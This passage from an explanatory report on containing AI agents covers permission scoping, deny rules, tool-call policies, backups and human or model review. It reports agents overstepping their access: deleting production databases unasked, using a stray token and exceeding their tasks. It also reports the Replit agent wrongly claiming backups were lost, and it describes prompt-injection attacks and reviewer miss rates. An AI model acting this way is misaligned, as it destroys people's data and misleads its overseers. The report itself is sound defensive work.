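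Agents can also expose data. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user data for two hours, and an Instagram support chatbot that let hackers take over thousands of accounts.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Credential or access | Separation from production | Check before the action | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
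| Replit | Direct access to the live database | None, since testing and live use shared one database | Written instructions only | Survived, though the agent said otherwise |
| Amazon Q | An over-broad token in the build system | The build token could change code that went to users | None that stopped the release | Not tested, because the code failed |
| Kiro | A role broader than expected | Engineers let the agent change a live system | No second person's approval, according to the press | Not reported |
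| DataTalks.Club | Permission to delete the whole platform | One Terraform set-up for a new site and a live one | The owner saw the plan and let it run | Deleted from the owner's view, found by AWS |
| PocketOS | A token found in an unrelated file | The token worked in staging and production | None | Deleted from the owner's view, restored by Railway |
| DN42 scan | Permission to rent large machines | Not relevant | No spending limit that acted in time | Not relevant |

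In most of these cases, the agents had excessive permissions. The PocketOS agent found a token that gave it more access. The agents at DataTalks.Club and Replit already had enough access to cause the accidents, so a search for stray credentials would not have prevented either one.

Three of the cases began with work that wasn't meant to affect live data. At PocketOS the agent was working in staging, at Replit it was developing an app during a freeze, and at DataTalks.Club it was setting up another website. The people involved thought of this work as separate from production, but the two shared credentials and databases.

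The incidents differ more in their causes than in the safeguards they lacked. The PocketOS agent made a deletion that nobody had requested, and if its later explanation is right, it also misjudged what the deletion would affect. Grigorev's agent was told to delete something but got the list wrong. An attacker targeted Amazon Q, and the DN42 agent seems to have badly misjudged the size of its task. Better judgement by the model might have prevented most of the accidents, but it would not have prevented the theft of the build token at Amazon.

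### Accidents without agents

People and ordinary software cause similar losses. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. Copies in other Google regions didn't protect the fund, but it also had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). In May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway's account. Railway (2026) reported that the suspension took down its control plane, and that services it ran outside Google later became unreachable too.

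Surprise bills are not new either. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) describes a man whose storage bucket happened to have the same name as a placeholder in a widely used program. Copies of the program sent the bucket 100 million requests in a day, which would cost about $500 at AWS's price. AWS refunded the bill as an exception.

These accidents support the view that weak permissions and badly placed backups are dangerous whether a person or an agent makes the request. Abdelwahab argues that agents are still different because they move faster, often lack a sense of what "production" means, and tend to continue after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Abdelwahab, who works for the company whose interface deleted the data, has an obvious interest in emphasizing the agent's role.

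The cases give the argument some support. A person working in staging would probably hesitate before using a token from an unrelated file to delete a disk. A fixed script wouldn't search for one, although it could repeat a programmer's mistake thousands of times. But Grigorev's agent warned against the shared set-up, and a person overruled it. The cases show that agents can cause a familiar kind of accident in new ways, but not that an agent is more likely than an engineer to cause one in the same job.

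### The limits of incident data

The publicly known incidents are those that somebody had a reason to publicize. Crane needed help and wanted to warn other customers, Lemkin was already posting daily about the app, and the Kiro case became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. A large company with a good backup may never mention a similar accident, and accidents that an engineer noticed and stopped in time are even less likely to become public.

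Some of the best-known collections of incidents come from companies that sell protection. Cyera, which sells software for monitoring agents, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reports that ServiceNow plans to be the "kill switch" for such agents. A commercial interest encourages broad definitions and dramatic descriptions, though it doesn't make the cases false.

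Articles that repeat a story can also add errors. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the PocketOS agent found an AWS key, but it was a Railway token. Leib wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product and places the recovery one day after the deletion instead of two. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the correct date for the accident, but it is based on three reports. Ten articles about PocketOS may contain little more evidence than Crane's post and Railway's reply.

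Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show how often agents cause them, because that also depends on how many times agents acted with comparable access and did no harm. Nobody has published a reliable count. If Cyera's 188 cases came from a million tasks with that access, the rate would be about one in 5,300, but if they came from a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million. Checking Amazon's claim that AI tools are no more error-prone than people would require the same figures for engineers doing similar work. Fernhill can use the cases to look for stray tokens and exposed backups, but not to estimate how often its own agent will delete something.

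## How can an agent's permissions be limited to its task?

Although Fernhill can't predict how often its operations agent will misjudge something, it can limit the damage in advance. Fernhill has to start with the identity the agent acts under, because the cloud provider applies its rules to identities.

### Whose authority does the agent use?

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an engineer's credentials, as Amazon reportedly did with Kiro. The agent then has every permission the engineer has, and after an accident nobody can tell from the cloud's logs whether the engineer or the agent made a request. The company also can't cut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

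Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and role limits can read or change more data than intended. A separate account suits Fernhill's operations agent, which works overnight and doesn't act on behalf of a particular user.

It works less well for an agent that serves many people. Fernhill's support assistant, for instance, has to pass on the clinic's identity with each lookup. AWS lists failing to pass on identity among the common mistakes with agents, because every call then runs with the agent's own permissions.

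An agent's permissions can be limited through *delegated authority*, in which the credential names both the user and the agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" tokens, which let an agent act with a user's authority but not exceed it. Ideally, the service allows a request only if both the user and the agent are permitted to make it, and records both names.

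The chain of delegation often has more than two links. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count five: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the service that carries out the request. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

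### Tokens, sub-agents and secrets

Many web services delegate access through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without learning the password. The program gets a token with one or more *scopes*, such as permission to read email. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are usually *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. The agent at PocketOS could use the Railway token it found because Railway checked the token and not who presented it.

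A short lifetime and a narrow scope make a leaked token less dangerous. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that expires after an hour and works only for named repositories and permissions, according to Parkinson and colleagues. A service can also tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that each request needs fresh proof that the sender has the key. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested such a token in eight cases, including theft without the key and reuse of an old proof, and the service handled all eight correctly. Neither protection helps when the token's rightful holder makes a bad request.

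When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only some of its parent's authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that works this way. The software around the model limits the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent has read any files or tool output. The main agent then proposes how much authority each sub-agent needs, and the software grants authority only within that limit. If text in a file later hijacks the main agent, the agent may ask for too much authority, but it can't raise the limit.

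Agents with narrow permissions can still do more together than any of them could alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) examines what agents can do together when one writes something that another reads, and treats the power to approve someone else's access as a form of access. Suppose one Fernhill agent could only edit deployment settings and another could only apply them. Each would look harmless in a review, but together they could change anything in the booking service.

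A *secret broker* is a separate program that holds credentials so that the agent doesn't have to. It receives the agent's requests and adds the right credential to those it permits. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this separation. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however cleverly it reasons. But the agent can still misuse the access that the broker gives it. If the broker deletes disks on request, the agent can delete one without having a token. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds many secrets, and it can't protect a token that somebody has left in an ordinary file.

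### Ceilings in the cloud account

A *permission boundary* is an upper limit that an administrator sets on a role's permissions. In AWS, the role can generally do something only if its own policy and the boundary both allow it, so the limit holds even if a colleague adds full administrative rights to the role. But the boundary no longer applies if the agent obtains a different role, so the administrator also has to restrict which roles the agent can assign or take on.

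An *organisation-wide deny rule* covers this gap. In AWS, such rules go in service control policies, which apply to nearly every identity in the accounts they cover, including administrators. A denial in one of these policies overrides any permission granted inside the account, so it holds whatever role the agent obtains there.

Such a rule also changes the calculation of reachable authority (everything an agent can do with the permissions and credentials it can obtain). If D is the set of denied actions, each round becomes

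Pₖ₊₁ = (Pₖ ∪ {permissions of c : Pₖ is enough to obtain c}) \ D

where the backslash means "without". The starting set also loses anything in D. Because the denial applies in every round, it can take away much more than D itself. In the earlier example, an agent created a job under the deployment role, read the stored secrets and found an administrator's key among them. If D includes reading those secrets, the agent still gets the rest of the deployment role's permissions in the first round, but it never gets the key, and the process stops there. If D includes only deleting databases, the agent ends up with everything else an administrator can do. A denial early in the chain is therefore usually worth more than one at the end.

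Some program usually needs the secrets, though, so Fernhill would have to exempt that program's role from the deny rule. An agent that obtained the exempt role could then reach the secrets. Deny rules also have no effect on a key for another company's service, such as Railway. AWS does not apply them to the account that manages the organisation, so no agent should work in that account.

Fernhill could deny three actions throughout its production account: deleting the customer database or its backups, changing what any role may do, and switching off the logs. An engineer who needs to do one of these would log in under a separate identity with a physical security key. Fernhill can't deny resizing the booking service, because that is the agent's job. Rules in the cloud account are also poorly suited to limits that depend on what the agent has already done that night.

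### Checking each tool call

The harness, the ordinary program that runs the agent's tools, is a better place for such limits. When the model produces a tool call, the harness can check the tool, its inputs and the circumstances before running the call.

Many agents lack a check on each use of a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited let developers choose which tools an agent has, but had no built-in check on each use of them. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine of the 35 developers interviewed described controlling which data their agents could access and which tools they could call. Others may have had controls they didn't mention, but nine is still few for such a basic precaution.

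A policy for Fernhill's operations agent might look like this:

```
Refuse every request that no rule allows.

ALLOW read_logs(service)
    if service is the booking service

ALLOW restart(server)
    if server belongs to the booking service
    and the agent has restarted it fewer than 3 times this hour

ALLOW resize(service, machines)
    if service is the booking service
    and machines is between 4 and 12
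    and the agent removes no more than 2 machines in an hour

FORBID delete(anything)
    even if another rule allows it
```

Suppose the service is running on eight machines at two in the morning, and the agent makes three requests:

1. **At 2:00 it asks to resize the service to six machines.** The tool is on the list, six is between four and twelve, and the agent hasn't removed any machines in the past hour. The harness carries out the request.
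2. **At 2:20 it asks for four machines.** The tool and the number are acceptable, but the agent would have removed four machines in 20 minutes. The harness refuses and tells the agent why.
3. **At 2:40 it asks to go back to an earlier version of the booking software.** An attacker has planted a false diagnosis in the error log, and the agent believes it. No rule mentions changing versions, so the harness refuses.

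The policy blocked the third request without having to detect the attack. It would also have blocked the request if a faulty release really had caused the errors, and an engineer would then have had to fix the problem by hand. The policy can't determine whether the first request was sensible either, but the agent can remove only two machines before somebody has an hour to notice, and it can never leave fewer than four.

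This arrangement also makes it safer for the agent's work to involve creating machines and assigning roles to them. The resizing tool has the permissions to do both and always gives new machines the same role. The agent supplies only a service name and a number.

This works only if the agent has no other way to act. If it also has a command line and a cloud credential, it can bypass the policy by sending requests straight to the control plane. Fernhill should combine the check with a broker, so that the agent can use a credential only for requests that pass the check. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the policy file.

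### Rules written for each task

Fernhill can write the operations agent's policy by hand because the agent does the same few jobs every night. A general assistant might book a flight in the morning and reconcile a budget in the afternoon. A policy broad enough to cover both tasks would also allow many actions that neither task requires.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a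 stranger, but no rule allows sending email.

The model that updates the policy sees the same emails, so they could mislead it too. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver checks whether there is a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks, so no language model takes part in the decision.

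Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The system was set to approve every expansion of permissions, as a careless user might, so the solver contributed little to this result, which mostly shows that the model wrote good policies. The first policy, without later updates, reduced the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

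*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that planted text could still lead Progent to relax its policy. The approval step prevents this only if the person approving pays attention. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, so paying attention should be easier than if a person had to approve every action. Progent also can't prevent an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

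MiniScope calculates an agent's permissions instead of using a model to choose them. Zhu and colleagues start from the permission scopes that services already publish and treat a scope as more sensitive if it covers more tools. The agent submits a plan, and an optimisation program finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The user can approve a new scope once or permanently, much like app permissions on a phone.

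MiniScope's weak point is that it relies on the agent's plan. If a planted instruction has added a step that deletes emails, MiniScope will correctly find the smallest permission for deleting emails, and the user has to notice the problem. The MiniScope paper measures how small the permissions are and doesn't test attacks. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the paper also doesn't discuss whether the best set of permissions is unique. One set might let an agent read all of a user's email, and another might let it read a few emails and the calendar. Both might be enough for the task, but neither is smaller than the other, because each allows something the other doesn't.

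Zhu and colleagues found that, given a plan and a list of permission scopes, leading commercial models of 2025 chose the best set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Human developers also made mistakes. ChatGPT's Gmail connection asked for access to 50 operations when its tools needed 32, and its permissions let it change and delete emails although OpenAI advertised it as read-only.

A tool's description may not match what the tool does. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and Giloni, 2026) therefore uses code and past runs to determine what each tool does before deployment. During a task, it offers the agent only the tools suited to the current step and checks each call. The paper reports far fewer successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, with high task performance.

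### Permission for one exact action

Sharma and colleagues think scopes are the wrong starting point. A scope can permit transfers but can't limit the agent to sending Bob $100. Narrower scopes don't solve this, because the right amount may depend on information that another service returns partway through the task.

In the PAuth system, the user's request serves as the agent's permission. Each service uses a language model once per task to translate the request into simple code, and an ordinary program uses that code to work out the exact call the service should expect. Suppose a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase expects a payment to Citi of one quarter of whatever balance Citi reports. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't change it on the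 way to Chase.

In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 clearly worded tasks and stopped all 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the recipient or skipping a budget check. With the tasks' original wording, which was sometimes vaguer, 71 of the 100 ran without a question to the user. Translating a task cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model, and every service involved has to pay this.

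These results are excellent for precise tasks, but PAuth requires both services that run language models and requests that have a definite answer. "Keep the booking service running overnight" doesn't imply any exact call. For work like this, someone has to state limits rather than actions, as Fernhill's policy does.

### Labels and the origin of data

Another approach restricts what an agent may do after it has read something untrustworthy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that does this with *mandatory access control*, in which central rules apply that individual users and programs can't override. SEAgent has a fixed set of labels for every agent, tool and document store, and it keeps a graph of where information has travelled as the agent works. The rules specify which paths to allow, which to block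 and when to ask the user.

One example is a smart home where guests may leave messages but not open the front door. The owner's assistant is allowed to do both, so a guest could leave a message telling it to open the door. A rule about tools alone would permit this, but a rule about paths can block the door control when the instruction came from a guest's message.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or a second injection benchmark, and SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, which excludes accidents like the one at PocketOS. Labels could still prevent such an accident, for instance by blocking an agent that works in staging from using production tools, but these tests don't measure that.

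CaMeL and FIDES, two earlier designs, also track where data came from. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that in both, the agent first writes a program for the whole task, which other software can analyse. CaMeL takes the program's steps from the user's request, so an email can supply an address but can't add a step. FIDES labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and uses the labels to restrict what the agent can do with it. Shi and colleagues, whose system competes with both, object that CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent and makes it less useful, and that FIDES needs labels for every data source in advance. CaMeL would probably work poorly for fault-finding, because an operations agent has to read the logs before it knows which steps to take.

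### Putting a price on privilege

The systems described so far restrict the agent from outside, and the agent can plan without considering its permissions until a request fails. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, which shows the agent how much of its budget each permission would use. The agent normally holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner, by drawing on a budget that refills slowly. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden regardless of how much budget remains.

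In their main example, no agent may have all three of the following in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send something outside. The cost per minute is

cost = s × (sum of h × w over the borrowed permissions)

where w is the power of a permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering) and h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The third would make it infinite, so the system refuses.

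For example, a coding agent that has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input, uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute when it borrows permission to read the code. Permission to write to a public repository adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units for 20 minutes. If the agent instead reads first, asks for write access once it understands the fault, and gives both permissions back when it finishes, it has write access for only six minutes and the whole job uses 93 units.

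In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the system blocks it from publishing anything. The block stays in place after the agent loses access to the repositories, because their contents may still be in its context. Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the rules, and the simulation isn't evidence that real agents would plan this way.

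Parkinson and colleagues later tested part of the idea by adding privilege labels to tools. The labels reduced early use of the powerful tools, but on most models they mainly delayed their use. With Qwen3.5-397B, use of powerful tools after every modest one had failed once rose by 15.1 percentage points, which offset most of the early reduction.

The labels helped more when combined with an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and retry at the same privilege level. The same model then completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Irrelevant labels about response times didn't help any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. Privilege labels seem worth adding to an agent's tools because this takes little effort, but in about half of the scenarios the model still used a powerful tool or failed to complete the task, which is too often for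 labels to replace a check.

| System | What sets the limit | Test | Attacks or wrong calls | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules that a model writes for each task | AgentDojo and a second benchmark, ASB | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB | About as many tasks completed |
| MiniScope | Scopes calculated from the agent's plan | Artificial requests for ten real applications | Not tested | 1–6% slower; simulated users confirmed 18–60% of requests |
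| AgenTRIM | Tools filtered at each step | AgentDojo | Substantially fewer successful attacks | High task performance |
| PAuth | Exact calls derived from the request | 100 tasks and 634 wrong calls | All wrong calls stopped | 71–100% of tasks ran without a question |
| SEAgent | Fixed labels and rules about paths | AgentDojo and InjecAgent | No successful attacks | About as many tasks completed |
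| Elastic least privilege | A budget and forbidden combinations | One simulation | Publication refused, but eight private repositories exposed | Not tested |

Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the tests differ and each team tested its own design. An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much damage the successful attacks did. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* describes a trial of 80 scenarios in which agents with the same 20% rate of successful attacks did very different amounts of damage. For Fernhill, one deleted database would matter more than a hundred unnecessary restarts.

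### Who writes the policy, and when?

All these designs need a person or program to decide what a task requires, usually before the agent has discovered what it involves. Ji and colleagues define excess privilege as any action outside the smallest set that fulfils the request, but acknowledge that this set often isn't known in advance. Follow-up requests make the decision harder. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a company can clear the agent's memory and write a new policy for each request, which is secure but throws away useful work. If the company keeps the memory, whatever writes the new policy may be exposed to untrusted text.

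People who know the task well write the most dependable policies. Shi and colleagues cut the attack success rate on ASB from 3.9% to zero by adding their own rules, but they already knew which tools to trust. They say that even a person without that knowledge would struggle to identify the malicious tools. Handwritten rules also need maintenance, and a mistake can leave a security gap or break something that worked.

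A model can write a policy in seconds for a task that nobody foresaw, but the evidence on how well such policies work is mixed. Progent's first policies stopped most attacks, while in MiniScope's tests even the best models often chose more access than necessary. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. It still seems wise for a person to set the maximum permissions and let the model choose only within them.

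A policy can also be learned from experience. In elastic least privilege, the system suggests adding a permission to the agent's baseline if the agent keeps borrowing it, and removing permissions that go unused. The owner decides, because frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is safe to hold all the time, and an unused one may still be needed. Noyan proposes a classifier to determine which tools a task needs, within limits set by the agent's role and a list of forbidden combinations, and provides a synthetic dataset for this purpose.

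Whoever writes the policy, it will sometimes refuse a legitimate request. If Fernhill's agent makes 200 legitimate requests a night and the policy wrongly refuses 1% of them, that is two refusals a night, each of which could wake an engineer. After a week of this, somebody will probably loosen a rule in the middle of the night without much thought, so wrong refusals are a security problem as well as a nuisance. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates an agent's tools from each other, wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless work that used several tools.

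A refusal may also change what the agent does next. In the tool-label experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when everything worked. After temporary errors, it turned to one too early in 56.6%. The experiment didn't include refusals, but an agent might respond to them in the same way. Progent's standard refusal message includes an instruction to try other tools or inputs, which is risky unless every tool goes through the check.

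Fernhill can estimate its rate of wrong refusals before it relies on the policy. For two weeks, the harness could record the requests it would have refused but let them through, while the deny rules in the cloud account protect the database and backups. An engineer would then review the list and, for each legitimate request, either add a rule allowing it or leave that job to a person.

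## How can harmful changes be stopped or undone?

A policy can allow or forbid Fernhill's operations agent to delete servers, but it can't ensure that the agent deletes only the right ones. Fernhill does need to delete some things, because old test databases cost money and may contain patients' names. Other safeguards therefore check each change before it happens or allow it to be reversed afterwards.

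### From proposal to change

Many companies manage their cloud resources with Terraform or a similar program, which works from text files called *infrastructure code*. Suppose a Fernhill engineer asks an agent to encrypt the customer database's disk. The change could go through five steps:

1. The agent edits one line of the infrastructure code. It has no permission to change the production account.
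2. Terraform compares the code with the existing resources and produces a *plan*, a list of what it would create, change or delete. In this example the provider can't encrypt an existing disk, so the plan is to delete the database and create an empty one.
3. An automatic check reads the plan and rejects it, because a rule forbids deleting any database.
4. If a plan passes the check, an engineer or a second system reviews it.
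5. A deployment program with its own role carries out the approved plan.

The plan is useful because a harmless-looking edit can have a drastic effect. But it lists only operations, so it might show that a server will be removed but not that the server sends patients their appointment reminders.

A plan can also go out of date. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, warns in *terraform plan command* that other changes to a system may alter what an earlier plan would do. Fernhill can save the plan and have the deployment program run that file. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, this makes exactly the approved changes, even if the infrastructure has changed since. The approved changes may no longer be suitable by then, so approvals should expire quickly. Saved plans also need protection because they can contain passwords in readable form.

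A lost or outdated state file can also make the plan wrong, as happened at DataTalks.Club. If the file is missing, the plan contains only additions, so a check that looks for deletions will pass it.

By default, Terraform keeps its state file on the computer where it runs. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* recommends shared remote storage with locking, so that two people can't run Terraform on the same resources at once. Large companies often skip the comparison with real resources because it takes too long. The plan may then be wrong even with the right state file. Fernhill is small enough to make the comparison every time.

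HashiCorp's hosted service can check each plan against written rules, such as a ban on new deployments on Fridays (HashiCorp's *Policy enforcement overview*). The training company KodeKloud notes that rules can also reject a plan whose estimated cost is too high. A failed check may produce only a warning, or it may stop the change unless someone with the right permission overrides it. The agent shouldn't have that permission. Rules also don't stop harmful changes that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a ban on deleting databases doesn't prevent a network change that cuts the database off from the booking service.

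Rules that block harmful changes should be kept outside the files that the agent can edit. Terraform has a setting that blocks any plan to destroy a particular resource, but HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* notes that the setting stops working once somebody removes the resource's code. An agent that deleted a database's code while tidying up would also remove the database's protection.

The pipeline also has to be the only route to production. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion straight to the control plane, where no plan or review step could stop it. Fernhill's agent should have read-only credentials for the resources that the pipeline manages, and it shouldn't be able to edit the deployment program. Terraform can run code from a proposal during planning, so the planning job also needs a read-only role.

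### Locks and delays

A *deletion lock* blocks control-plane requests to delete a resource, even from people whose roles would allow it. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* explains that Azure locks cover only control-plane operations. A lock on a database server prevents anyone from deleting the server, but a program with access to the data can still delete every row. Anyone with the Owner role, including an agent, can remove the lock.

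Locks can get in the way of normal work. Microsoft warns that a lock can stop a machine learning cluster from removing idle machines, which then continue to cost money. AWS has a similar protection for groups of resources, but it is off by default, according to AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted*. AWS acknowledges that engineers who change such a group often have to keep switching the protection off and on. They may forget to switch it back on. A lock suits Fernhill's customer database, which should almost never be deleted, better than its booking servers, which are created and deleted every night.

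With *delayed deletion*, the provider takes a deleted resource out of use but keeps it for a while. Railway now keeps it for 48 hours. The service still goes down, but the owner can restore the resource without a backup if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used disk at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before Fernhill's engineers are back at work.

The delay doesn't cover data deleted inside a running database. When docrocket-mad asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, Railway replied that the cases were very different. PocketOS had lost a whole disk, which Railway's safeguards cover, while docrocket-mad had deleted the contents of a database on a disk that still existed.

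### Backups that the agent can't delete

Fernhill should keep copies of its nightly backups in a backup account, separate from production, that the agent cannot change either directly or through anything it can take control of. A job in the backup account should fetch the copies, so that no production identity needs permission to write there. For training data, the production account sends the copies to the research account instead, because the research account is less trusted.

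Fernhill also needs to keep older copies. If an agent merges the wrong patients' records for ten days before anyone notices, the last ten nightly backups contain the mistake. A live replica of the database can't replace these backups, because it copies a deletion within seconds. Restoring a nightly backup can still lose up to a day of bookings, so Fernhill might also save a continuous record of changes.

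A *restore drill* tests whether the backups work. Every few months, an engineer could restore the latest copy into an empty account, start the booking service, look up some appointments and record how long this took. The drill may show that the backups are encrypted with a key that exists only in the production account, so they would be unreadable if an agent deleted everything there.

Backups can't undo every kind of harm. They can't retrieve patients' messages that an agent has published, or money it has spent.

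### Gradual changes and firm limits

In a *staged rollout*, Fernhill would install a new version of its software on one of eight booking servers, watch for errors and then update the others. This catches faults that appear quickly but may miss one that appears only under Monday morning's traffic. It also doesn't help with the customer database, because there is only one.

Limits on how often an agent can act give people time to notice a problem. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the DevOps engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Fernhill's tool-call policy limits restarts and removals per hour. When the agent reaches a limit, the harness could also alert an engineer, because repeated repairs may mean the agent has misunderstood the fault.

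A billing alert sends a message when recorded spending passes a threshold, but it doesn't stop the machines. Charges can take a day to appear, so even an automatic shutdown triggered by an alert may come too late, as the case of the agent that scanned DN42 showed. An effective spending cap has to apply before the agent rents anything. Fernhill's policy allows at most twelve machines. If the agent's role also permits only one type of machine, at $0.50 an hour, those machines can't cost more than $6 an hour, or $144 a day. Network traffic and calls to paid services need separate limits.

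### Do people read what they approve?

An engineer reviewing an agent's plan may catch a harmful change because they know, for example, that a server marked "unused" sends appointment reminders. But many people approve agents' requests without reading them closely. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March 2026. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

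Surveys suggest that developers review agents' actions less carefully than the code agents write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers described how they work with coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but knowing about the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review actions closely.

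Some approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

Letting people write permission rules in advance may not stop an agent from going beyond its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for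 four kinds of action, and allowed about 60% of the excessive ones. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about. Engineers protecting their own database might do better, but Fernhill should still prefer "never" to "ask" for anything it must not lose.

Many users had stopped answering permission prompts before vendors changed the defaults. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting Claude Code run some commands without asking, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off. In August, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it has since become the default on every plan. *How Agents Ask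 for Permission* (2026) argues that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. They may do this better if they are asked less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve almost all permission requests but reject 39% of the written plans it presents. Some rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, but they at least suggest that people read the plans. Fernhill could require one approval for each infrastructure plan, with deletions listed first.

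### Review by a second model

An automatic reviewer is usually another language model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's version receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of the agent's tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions. If it blocks an action, the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

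In Anthropic's study, most of the professional testers approved a dangerous command, while the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

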